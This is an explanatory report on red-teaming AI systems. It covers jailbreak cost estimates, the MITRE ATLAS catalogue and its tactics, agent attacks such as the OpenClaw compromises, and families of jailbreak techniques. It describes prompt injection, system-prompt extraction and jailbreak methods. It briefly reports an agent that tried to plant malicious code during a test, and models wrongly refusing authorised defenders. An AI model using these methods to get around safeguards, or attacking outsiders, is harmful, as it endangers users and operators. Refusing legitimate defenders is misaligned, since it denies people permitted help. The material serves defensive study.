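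FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attacker would spend on API fees before finding one jailbreak that works on at least 75% of a domain's requests. It assumes the attacker tries candidate jailbreaks in random order and first tests each on eight requests. Only candidates that work on at least half of those go on to a test of about 100 requests. The expected cost is roughly the number of candidates tried, times the average number of attempts per candidate, times the price of an attempt. A correction keeps near-copies of one jailbreak from counting as separate discoveries.

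If no candidate works, FAR.AI can give only a lower bound on the cost. Its estimates varied more than a hundredfold between models, and changing the settings altered the amounts but not the ranking. FAR.AI assumes that the attacker already has its software and never adapts an attack to the model's replies, and it leaves out the attacker's own labour. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

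### Scoring the request and the answer separately

The same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user wants it for. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale, a company that tests AI models for developers, uses two scores to account for this. Graders first score the request without seeing the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They ignore cover stories and score what the user is actually asking for.

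Graders then score the answer by what the user would still have to do to cause harm. Someone who gets an explanation of an attack must still write the program and find a victim, while someone who gets a working program only has to find a victim. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so if three harmless-looking pieces combine into a working tool, they score it as a working tool. Together, the two scores determine how serious the finding is.

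Scale calls the second score "capability uplift", but it shows how complete the answer is. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift more strictly, as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Measuring that increase would require a comparison with people using other tools.

Scale also counts it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. Its testers write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Wrongly refusing requests is a particular concern in computer security, where defenders often ask the same questions as attackers. Scale AI's *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 real examples from a college cyber-defence competition and found that models sometimes refused authorised defenders.

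### Comparing a system before and after a repair

In the HackAgent results, attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Some of that difference may come from a stronger attacker rather than weaker defences, because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 and hasn't repeated the Fable 5 test with it.

A fair comparison uses the same targets and gives attackers the same resources, including time, computing power and number of attempts. It also needs enough attempts to detect a change. If an attack works 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent attempts will all fail, even if the developer has fixed nothing.

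The judge should stay the same too, but that may not be enough. A repair can change how a model words its answers, which may change how often the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system. That means having people check a sample of answers from before and after the repair.

The system's configuration must also stay the same, because it can matter as much as the model. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attackers' success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

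Finally, the test needs attacks that the developer did not use to make the repair. Timm and colleagues adapt public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. If a developer trains a model on 500 reported attacks and retests it on the same 500, a good result may mean only that the model has learned to recognise those attacks. Setting aside 100 of them for the test before training gives a better idea of whether the repair stops close variants. Testing against an adaptive attacker still requires new attacks devised after the repair.

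## How MITRE ATLAS is structured

MITRE ATLAS is a free public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It gives each attack a name and an identifier, which makes it easier for teams to compare their findings. ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the catalogue with help from companies and researchers.

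### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATT&CK divides an intrusion into stages, such as getting in, stealing passwords and moving to other machines, and lists known methods for each. This structure works well for attacks on computers, but someone can attack an AI model without breaking into a computer, for example by publishing corrupted data that a developer later uses for training.

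MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors created a first catalogue of such attacks, the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, in October 2020. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS the following June. According to MITRE's release notes, *June 2021* (2021), 14 of that version's 16 tactics and several of its techniques came from ATT&CK.

Describing a real attack may require both ATLAS and ATT&CK. An attacker might steal an employee's password with a phishing email, use it to reach the machines where a company trains its models, and then attack a model. ATT&CK covers the earlier steps in much more detail than ATLAS. In April 2026 its section on business networks contained 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

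ATT&CK and ATLAS share a layout but have relatively few direct links. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) assessed 333 ATT&CK techniques and found that MITRE publishes explicit cross-references to ATLAS for 33 of them. The researchers matched the rest by tactic and labelled those matches as their own inferences. The division between the catalogues is also becoming less clear, because MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month.

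### The parts of the catalogue

A 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team shows how the parts of ATLAS fit together. The target was an internal model that automatically allocated cloud computing resources. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, the team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy. It then looked for inputs that the copy mishandled and used them to make the real model approve resources it should have denied.

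A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. Microsoft's team wanted to prepare its attack before using it on the real model, a goal that ATLAS calls AI Attack Staging. A technique is a way to reach such a goal, such as building a stand-in for the target, which is called Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005). A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. The team made its stand-in by querying the target, which is the sub-technique Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001). Using a ready-made model as the stand-in is a separate sub-technique.

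The same technique can serve more than one tactic. Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) means giving a model an input that it gets wrong. If the model checks faces at a door, fooling it gets the attacker in. If it scans files for malware, fooling it helps the attacker avoid detection.

Identifiers in ATLAS are more stable than names. In 2025 MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. It has also replaced "ML" with "AI" in many names, so older copies of the catalogue can look more different from the current version than they are. One such copy was published in 2024 by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. A team that records the identifier as well as the name can still find an entry after it is renamed.

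Mitigations are defensive measures that MITRE links to techniques. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), by EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals, gives examples. For attacks that repeatedly query a model to extract information, the mitigations include restricting queries and keeping logs. For prompt injection, they include guardrails, written guidelines for the model, and logs. These are general kinds of defence, so a developer can't tell from the catalogue whether a particular repair will work.

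Case studies describe particular attacks step by step, with the technique used at each step. One covers Slack AI, an assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could get the assistant to leak data. MITRE's entry for this attack, AML.CS0035, lists the actor, target and date (cited in Damianakis and Psounis, *SoK*, 2026). MITRE created the entry in November 2025, more than a year after the incident.

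The case studies include both red-team demonstrations and incidents that happened outside tests, so counting them does not give the number of criminal attacks. One of the older incidents involves Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public in 2016. Users coordinated to feed it abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

### The 16 tactics

MITRE's release of 27 May 2026, version 2026.05, contains these tactics:

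| Tactic | Identifier | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | AML.TA0002 | Learn about the target and how it uses AI |
| Resource Development | AML.TA0003 | Obtain or build what the attack needs, such as data, tools or accounts |
| Initial Access | AML.TA0004 | Get a first foothold in the system |
| AI Model Access | AML.TA0000 | Gain some way of using or examining the model |
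| Execution | AML.TA0005 | Get the attacker's code or instructions to run |
| Persistence | AML.TA0006 | Keep a foothold or continue influencing the system |
| Privilege Escalation | AML.TA0012 | Gain more permissions than the system should allow |
| Defense Evasion | AML.TA0007 | Avoid detection or get past safeguards |
| Credential Access | AML.TA0013 | Steal passwords, keys or other secrets used to log in |
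| Discovery | AML.TA0008 | Explore the system from inside |
| Lateral Movement | AML.TA0015 | Move from one part of the victim's systems to another |
| Collection | AML.TA0009 | Gather data or model files worth stealing |
| AI Attack Staging | AML.TA0001 | Prepare an attack tailored to the model |
| Command and Control | AML.TA0014 | Communicate with systems the attacker has compromised |
| Exfiltration | AML.TA0010 | Take data, or the model itself, out of the system |
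| Impact | AML.TA0011 | Disrupt, damage or misuse the system |

The tactics run roughly from preparation to harm, but an attacker can skip stages or go back to earlier ones. Secondary sources don't always list the tactics in the same order. For example, ATT&CK has Lateral Movement just after Discovery, while CyberDefenders lists it just before Impact.

AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are the only ATLAS tactics without a counterpart in ATT&CK. Under AI Model Access, what attackers can do depends on how much of the model they can reach. A customer can only send inputs and read answers, while someone with the model's parameters can inspect them and test attacks in private. Attackers may not need to break in, because many companies sell access to their models.

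AI Attack Staging includes building a copy of the target, crafting inputs to mislead it and preparing a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a chosen signal. An attacker can do much of this on their own computers, where the defender cannot see it. Microsoft's team, for example, could look for mistakes by testing inputs on its copy instead of sending each one to the real model.

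In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two new ones, Stealth (broadly, hiding from defences) and Defense Impairment (broadly, weakening them). MITRE had not made this change in ATLAS a month later. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), which reproduces part of MITRE's data file for version 2026.05, still lists Defense Evasion.

As a result, a team that combines the catalogues has to translate between them. For example, disguising a request so that a classifier misses it is close to Stealth, while switching off the classifier impairs a defence. Both could come under Defense Evasion in ATLAS.

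### Where the main attack classes fit

Jailbreaks, prompt injection, membership inference and training-data extraction correspond to these entries:

| Attack | ATLAS name | Identifier | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | LLM Jailbreak | AML.T0054 | Privilege Escalation; Defense Evasion |
| Prompt injection entered directly by a user | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | AML.T0051.000 | Execution |
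| Prompt injection through material the model reads, such as a web page | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | AML.T0051.001 | Execution |
| Prompt injection that takes effect after a later action or event | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | AML.T0051.002 | Execution |
| Membership inference | Exfiltration via AI Inference API: Infer Training Data Membership | AML.T0024.000 | Exfiltration |
| Getting a language model to output memorised training data | LLM Data Leakage | AML.T0057 | Exfiltration |
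| Reconstructing training data from a model's outputs | Exfiltration via AI Inference API: Invert AI Model | AML.T0024.001 | Exfiltration |

"LLM" stands for large language model, and an inference API is an API for querying a model.

The tactics reflect what the attacker gains. Prompt injection belongs under Execution because, when it succeeds, the system carries out the attacker's instructions, much as it would run malicious code. A jailbreak gives a user something the safeguards should have denied them, which resembles gaining extra permissions on a computer.

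An attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, getting a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, and a prompt injection by its method, overriding the instructions of an application or user. Making a translation tool write harmless computer code is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak. If a model has no instructions from an application or user to override, a trick that gets it to answer a dangerous question is only a jailbreak.

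Under these definitions, the tester who got the garden shop's discount code with a story about a lost handbook used direct prompt injection. The result also fits Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056), which covers getting a model to reveal its operator's instructions. Recording both identifiers, rather than choosing one, would show how the tester attacked and what the tester obtained.

ATLAS's entries match training-data extraction less exactly. LLM Data Leakage covers leaked training data, but also private information from other users or from documents connected to the model. A developer who sees only that identifier can't tell whether the leak came from the training data or a customer database, and the two would need quite different fixes. Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) sounds similar but means copying the model's behaviour, not recovering its training data.

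### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE began labelling techniques by the evidence for their use in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is Feasible if someone has shown that it works in a research or academic setting. It is Demonstrated if a red-team exercise or other demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic system that uses AI. It is Realized, the highest level, if a real attacker has used it in an incident.

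For example, if a university group showed that an attack can recover training data from a small model built for the experiment, that would support the label Feasible. If a red team then used the technique to recover customer records from a realistic copy of a company's chatbot, that would be enough for Demonstrated. The technique would become Realized if a criminal used it against a company. Red team exercises can therefore change a technique's label, but they can't establish that it is Realized.

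The labels help separate attacks that criminals already use from those that researchers have only shown to be possible. MITRE later added a filter to the ATLAS website so that defenders could sort techniques this way. But the definitions don't cover how often an attack works, how much it costs or how much harm it does. A technique that one criminal used once can have the same label as one that criminals use every day.

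The labels are also based on past evidence, so they don't show how well any product is defended now. A technique may be labelled Realized because of an incident on a single system that the developer has since fixed. Conversely, a Feasible label may only mean that nobody has publicly tested the technique on a realistic system. A team deciding what to test should therefore consider its own product as well as the label.

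### New techniques for agents

Many recent additions to ATLAS concern AI agents. A chatbot that follows an attacker's instructions may write something harmful, but an agent may also send an email, delete a file or pass on a password. MITRE developed a large group of the agent attack techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents.

MITRE's September 2025 update lists seven new techniques and eight new sub-techniques, nearly all about agents or the data and tools connected to them. One is AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker plants content that continues to affect an agent's behaviour. Its two sub-techniques cover content in the current conversation and content in the agent's long-term memory. The difference matters for fixes because starting a new conversation may remove the first kind but not the second.

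The update also added Discover AI Agent Configuration, in which an attacker finds out which tools an agent has, what knowledge its developer has given it and which events activate it. Another new technique is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker uses the agent's own tools to send data out, for example through its email account. The triggered form of prompt injection was added in the same update.

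The first update of 2026 included five more techniques that Zenity had helped to shape:

- AI Service API (AML.T0096) covers using the API of an AI service as part of a wider attack, which can make the traffic look legitimate.
- AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) covers using an agent's tools to find passwords and keys, for instance in a shared document store.
- AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) covers planting malicious content where an agent's tools will retrieve it.
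- AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) covers luring an agent that browses the web into clicking links, copying code or taking other unintended actions.
- Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) covers using an agent's tools to destroy files or other data.

Zenity also contributed a case study on SesameOp (AML.CS0042), a backdoor program whose operators sent commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. They used the service to hide their messages among legitimate traffic, and didn't need to jailbreak or mislead a model. The catalogue therefore includes some attacks in which AI is the attacker's tool rather than the target.

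Zenity has a commercial interest in drawing attention to attacks on agents, and many other contributors also sell security products or advice. That is a reason to check the evidence behind an entry, which the case studies and maturity labels make easier. The entries are still worth taking seriously, because companies that investigate attacks on agents are among the most likely to notice a new kind.

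### Growth and monthly releases

MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) and later release information give a fairly clear picture of how ATLAS has grown:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 (data version 2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (data version 5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 (version 2026.05) | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

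MITRE added 36 techniques in the four years to September 2025 and 35 in the next eight months. By then MITRE had more contributors, and companies were connecting models to more tools, which gave contributors new kinds of system to describe. The increase therefore doesn't mean that attackers were inventing methods several times faster.

The number of tactics has hardly changed. It fell from 16 to 15 at some point after 2021, but was back at 16 by November 2025. The tactic MITRE added that autumn was probably Lateral Movement, which has the highest identifier of the 16.

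Published totals for techniques often disagree because people count different things. EC-Council reported 170 techniques in August 2026, including sub-techniques, while CyberDefenders gives about 101 for the May release. The data format may have contributed to the confusion, since the file described in MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) lists techniques and sub-techniques together.

*MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, similarly reports 14 new techniques for agents in autumn 2025, although MITRE's list has 15 entries, more than half of which are sub-techniques. Vectra AI puts the total at 84 techniques in November 2025. Other websites repeat such figures, and one reference page, *MITRE ATLAS*, states that its counts come mainly from Vectra AI, not from MITRE's own changelog.

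Much of the recent work on ATLAS came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists 16 participating organisations, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, several banks and a hospital operator. The project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, ten mitigations and 20 case studies.

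Cunningham and Dotter also announced in May 2026 that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. Updates had been irregular until then. MITRE published 18 between June 2021 and October 2025, an average of about one every three months, but only three in 2024. MITRE has also introduced faster investigations for urgent cases, such as one on the AI agent OpenClaw that Sundar (2026) presented in February.

Version numbers now give the year and month of the release. Version 2026.08, which is newer than the one with 101 techniques, was available by early September, when Damianakis and Psounis consulted it for their study. MITRE also publishes the catalogue in formats that security software can read, so a company can update its tools without copying entries by hand. MITRE's public code repositories include ATLAS Agent, an AI assistant that answers questions about the catalogue.

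More frequent releases let MITRE include new attacks sooner, but they also make labels in old reports go out of date faster. A tester who recorded a delayed prompt injection before September 2025 could not have used the Triggered sub-technique, because it didn't exist yet. If the developer repeats that test a year later and uses the new label, someone comparing the two reports might mistake the old weakness for a new one. Recording the ATLAS version with the identifier and keeping the original label when adding a new one avoids this confusion.

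## How testers use ATLAS and what it leaves out

Testers can use ATLAS at several points in a red-team exercise, from choosing what to attack to choosing a fix. But ATLAS describes attacks in general, so they still have to test how well a particular product resists them.

### Uses before, during and after a test

Testers can start by going through the tactics and asking how an attacker might achieve each one against their own system. For the garden shop, Initial Access might come through the chat window or a product review that the chatbot reads, while Lateral Movement hardly matters if the chatbot isn't connected to other systems. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which the open-source AI agent's community maintains, applies the same approach to the agent, the messaging services it connects to and the marketplace where users download extra skills for it.

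The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. ATLAS provides such a vocabulary, although teams can also treat its list of techniques as a checklist.

Most serious attacks take several steps, and testers can plan them by chaining techniques. In an example from *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, the attacker plants a document for the model to retrieve, uses a jailbreak to get more out of the agent, and misuses one of its tools to reach a database. The review takes the surrounding steps from ATT&CK.

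MITRE has started turning such chains into emulation playbooks, which are scripts that reproduce an attacker's known behaviour. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and a team can run them with different models. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter announced plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's software for automating such exercises. A playbook should make it easier to repeat a test after a repair.

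After a successful attack, testers tag the finding with the techniques they used. Software can now do this for them. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a red-teaming agent made by their company, Dreadnode. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, runs them, rates the severity of each finding and maps the findings to ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 and a NIST risk framework.

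A wrong tag can lead a developer to the wrong repair. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) compared the defences that follow from correct ATT&CK tags with those that follow from tags assigned by software. If the software misses a technique, the organisation may never install the defence against it, and if it adds one that the attackers didn't use, the organisation may pay for a defence it doesn't need. The study used reports on conventional intrusions, so tools that tag attacks on AI may make more or fewer mistakes.

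Consistent tags also help a team compare incidents that look unrelated. If several attacks depend on the same technique, the team can reasonably start with the mitigations MITRE links to it.

### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE made this kind of comparison in February 2026, when it analysed OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people install on their own devices. OpenClaw answers users through services such as WhatsApp and Slack and can complete tasks without continuous supervision. Between 25 January and 3 February, security researchers reported four ways to compromise it. Sundar presented MITRE's analysis six days after the last report.

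In the first incident, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of MITRE's case study AML.CS0048, uses the agent's earlier name. It lists ten steps under nine tactics, and these are the main ones:

| Tactic | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | O'Reilly searched the internet for control interfaces and found hundreds |
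| Initial Access | The exposed interfaces gave O'Reilly a way in |
| Credential Access | O'Reilly found unencrypted keys to other services in the agent's configuration |
| Execution | O'Reilly gave the agent instructions through its control interface |
| Discovery | O'Reilly asked for the agent's system prompt and received it |
| Privilege Escalation | O'Reilly used the agent's skills to gain full control of the container, the isolated environment it ran in |
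| Exfiltration | O'Reilly could have used the keys to copy private conversations, but didn't |
| Impact | O'Reilly could have sent messages in the owner's name, but didn't |

Two teams could easily label the same step differently, even in a fairly simple attack like this one. PromptRiskDB labels the Execution step "Indirect", although O'Reilly typed straight into the control interface, which fits direct prompt injection better.

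The other three attacks started differently. Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a downloadable skill, whose download count passed 4,000 within an hour. Another researcher found that one click on a malicious link could let an attacker change OpenClaw's settings and take over the whole computer. The security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent, letting an attacker keep sending it commands.

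MITRE drew the steps of these attacks as a graph and looked for steps that recurred. The common techniques included prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. Sundar uses the term "chokepoints" for the techniques that attackers rely on. A defence at a chokepoint could obstruct several attacks at once.

For prompt injection, MITRE recommended guardrails and limits on the tools an agent can use when it handles untrusted data. For theft of data through the agent's tools, it also recommended that a person approve the agent's actions. But for changes to the agent's configuration, which MITRE had identified as an important place to defend, the report listed the mitigation as "Still Under Investigation".

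The chokepoints may not be the best place to fix a particular weakness. Guardrails against prompt injection would not have protected the keys that O'Reilly found, because the control interface displayed them. The owners could have stopped that attack at the start by taking the interface off the public internet. Four incidents are a small sample, and all came from security researchers, who may choose different methods from criminals.

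### What the catalogue does not record

A case study shows that an attack is possible, but readers need other sources to learn how many systems are exposed to it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the security company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet and found 28,663 addresses with exposed OpenClaw control panels. It linked 549 of the exposed systems to earlier breaches. MITRE's investigation used maturity labels as a rough guide to how likely an attack was, but the labels can't replace a count of exposed systems.

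ATLAS also doesn't give success rates for its techniques, though a single rate for each would mean little because models differ so much. Oathout and colleagues gave models the same 1,849 prompts asking for help with hacking. The leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time.

ATLAS also doesn't rate severity, and the number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of it. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score of 100 to a cyber espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, even though the attackers had used about as many ATT&CK techniques as medium-risk users did. They stood out because they had built software that let an AI agent carry out the stages of the attack largely by itself. Teams that use ATLAS therefore have to judge severity separately, and OpenClaw's threat model includes its own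 risk matrix.

ATLAS doesn't rate how well its mitigations work, or track whether a developer installed one and whether it still worked when retested. To find out whether a fix lasted, a developer needs a separate record of the original attack, the change made in response and the result of every retest. ATLAS identifiers can help organise that record.

### Why covering every technique is not enough

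A team might colour in each cell of the ATLAS matrix once it has tested that technique. But each cell covers a huge number of possible attacks, so a fully coloured matrix doesn't prove that the system is secure. For example, the team could colour in LLM Jailbreak after trying one famous prompt that the developer blocked a year ago.

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) examined a similar problem with the OWASP Top 10. The researchers ran 17 test attacks while varying the defences to find which defence covered which category. The coverage was brittle when they paraphrased the attacks. With so few attacks, one or two different results can also change the total noticeably, so the researchers want to replace raw counts with a score that accounts for statistical uncertainty.

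Users of ATT&CK have had this problem too. In a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense showed how high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in defences. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* found that ATT&CK had detection guidance for 88% of the techniques used against healthcare organisations, but listed an average of five data sources for detecting each exfiltration technique and only 0.67 for each reconnaissance technique.

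The healthcare researchers also warned against assuming that reconnaissance is unimportant just because few incident reports mention it. Attackers' earliest moves leave few traces to report. Likewise, if a part of ATLAS has few entries, those attacks could be rare or could have gone unnoticed.

Testing techniques one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. The garden shop might find that its chatbot reads reviews accurately and sends emails only to the right customers. But if the chatbot can do both, a planted instruction in a review might make it email customer records to an attacker.

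The matrix also can't include an attack that nobody has documented, which keeps speculation out but means that new attacks are added late. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents Cisco's own framework, criticised ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. It found gaps in the coverage of attacks that combine media, such as text and images, and of how agent systems coordinate their work. MITRE has since added many techniques for agents, so the second gap is probably smaller now.

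In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI. NIST says the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. On that view, a team would have to keep revisiting its coverage chart even if it could fill in every cell today.

The chart is more useful for finding what a team hasn't tested, which shows up as empty cells, than for judging how well it tested the rest. A filled cell means little until someone checks which attacks the team tried, how often and against which version.

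### How ATLAS differs from NIST, OWASP and ATT&CK

Other schemes divide up attacks differently from ATLAS. If a planted review did make the garden shop's chatbot email customer records to an attacker, the four schemes might describe it like this:

| Scheme | How it might describe the attack |
|---|---|
| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, followed by exfiltration through an agent's tool |
| NIST's taxonomy | An attack on the privacy of a deployed agent by someone who controls only some of the text it reads |
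| OWASP Top 10 | Two weaknesses in the application: prompt injection and excessive agency |
| ATT&CK | Mainly relevant if the attacker then uses the stolen records to break into the shop's other systems |

NIST published its draft taxonomy, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. NIST wants to establish a common language for future standards and guides. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories make the taxonomy particularly useful for writing a threat model, while ATLAS is better for planning the steps of a test. NIST's 2025 edition also discussed the limits of mitigations, which ATLAS users would otherwise have to research themselves.

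The OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications, currently in its 2025 edition, lists weaknesses for developers to address. One of them, "excessive agency", means giving a model more permissions or independence than it needs. This is a design mistake rather than a step in an attack, so the developer can fix it before anyone tries to exploit it. The list is a good starting point for a small team, but ten broad categories are too few to describe an attack in detail.

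ATT&CK had begun to overlap with ATLAS before MITRE added AI-focused techniques to it in October. The April 2026 version of ATT&CK mentioned prompt injections hidden in emails and documents, in an entry on invisible characters that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces. The October release, version 20, also includes a case in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems, and it lists 703 detection strategies for business networks. Testers who want to know whether a company would notice an intrusion around its model will therefore often need ATT&CK as well as ATLAS.

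### Harms without an attacker

Every ATLAS tactic assumes an adversary. MITRE's definition of Execution, for example, begins "The adversary is trying to run malicious code". If the garden shop's chatbot tells an ordinary customer that a poisonous plant is safe to eat, the failure falls outside the catalogue because there is no adversary. ATLAS also leaves out over-refusal and unprovoked discrimination. It includes harm to users only when the harm results from an attack. OWASP's list is somewhat broader here because it includes misinformation that a model produces without being attacked.

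Agents that exceed their instructions are harder to classify. In AISI's July 2026 accident, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public project, though no outsider had hijacked it. ATLAS could help investigators describe what the agent did, since a human attacker might have taken similar steps, but it would help much less in explaining why an agent with an authorised task attacked people outside the test. To find failures like these, testers also need to watch how systems handle ordinary requests and long tasks in a closed environment when nobody is attacking.

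## Jailbreaks

A jailbreak attempt often rephrases a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance. The model should refuse both versions because the harmful intent is the same, but the change in wording is enough to make it answer.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

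Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text, which teaches it many languages, styles and codes. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but the refusal examples can cover only some of the ways someone might make such a request.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first, "mismatched generalisation", is that a model's abilities extend further than its refusals. For example, a model may have learned to read an unusual encoding from its original training text, but seen no refusal examples that used it. It can then understand a harmful request in that encoding without recognising it as something to refuse.

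The second explanation is "competing objectives". Developers reward a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can bring the two into conflict. For instance, harmless-looking instructions about the style of an answer can make it hard for the model to refuse. Once the model starts to comply, it tends to continue, because in ordinary text people rarely start answering a question and then decline.

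To test these ideas, the researchers used them to design new attacks, which they tried on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests drawn from the two companies' red-team exercises, even though the companies had used such examples in safety training. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack, it failed on every request. This suggests that the attack depended on the conflict between its instructions and refusal, not just on its strange wording. However, the researchers counted any answer on the requested topic as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

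Those models are long out of date, but refusals still don't carry over reliably to new settings. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a lithium power bank in water. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot.

In some trials the model didn't recognise an object, but the gap remained when the researchers told the models what the objects were. The models refused the power-bank task in 68 of 70 attempts when asked to write a plan for the robot, but never when given the same list of objects and control of the arm. The test used only one wording for each task. It wasn't a test of jailbreaks, since the researchers made little or no effort to trick the models, but it shows that a gap in refusals can appear without an attacker looking for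 one.

A developer could narrow such gaps by training the model to refuse more, but the model would then also refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic writes in an account of its safeguards that, in computer security, harmful and legitimate requests differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which a model usually can't verify.

### The main families

Most published jailbreaks use one or more of these approaches:

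- **Role play:** The user gives the model a character or a fictional setting in which a harmful answer would fit the part.
- **Rewording or encoding:** The user puts the request in a form that the model understands but its safeguards may not recognise, such as a cipher or a less common language.
- **Gradual escalation:** The user starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over several messages.
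- **Automated search:** Software writes many prompts, checks how well each one works and uses the results to write better ones.

NIST (2025) links role play to competing objectives, and encoding to mismatched generalisation. Escalation and automated search are ways of conducting an attack, so an attacker can combine them with role play or encoding. Some automated methods need access to a model's parameters, but NIST notes that attacks found on an open-weight model can also work on closed ones.

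A model that resists one family of jailbreaks may not resist another. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models on fixed jailbreaks, ciphers and an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies, with higher scores meaning better resistance. Gemini 3 scored about 95 on fixed jailbreaks and 96 on ciphers, but only 20 on the adaptive attack. Grok 4.1 scored 99, 97 and 38, while Claude 4.5 scored at least 96 on all three. Gemini and Grok probably did worse on the adaptive attack because developers can train models on well-known jailbreaks and ciphers, but an adaptive search keeps producing prompts that weren't in the training data. Automated search also had some success against newer models in the HackAgent evaluation.

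### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides jailbreaks into three kinds by what they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that they are less likely to miss harmful ones, and calls this a safety margin. A minor jailbreak only gets answers to requests within this margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

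The company had a stake in how people applied these labels. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor, including one that had led the US government to restrict the model. But CNAS (2026), an American think tank, described the severity of that case as contested.

A universal jailbreak matters most when someone needs a model's help with many steps. Suppose a harmful project requires answers to 20 questions that the model should refuse. A narrow jailbreak might work for only one of them, leaving the user to find a new technique for each of the other 19. If each technique took an expert seven hours to find, all 20 would take 140 hours. With a universal jailbreak, the user finds one technique and can reuse it.

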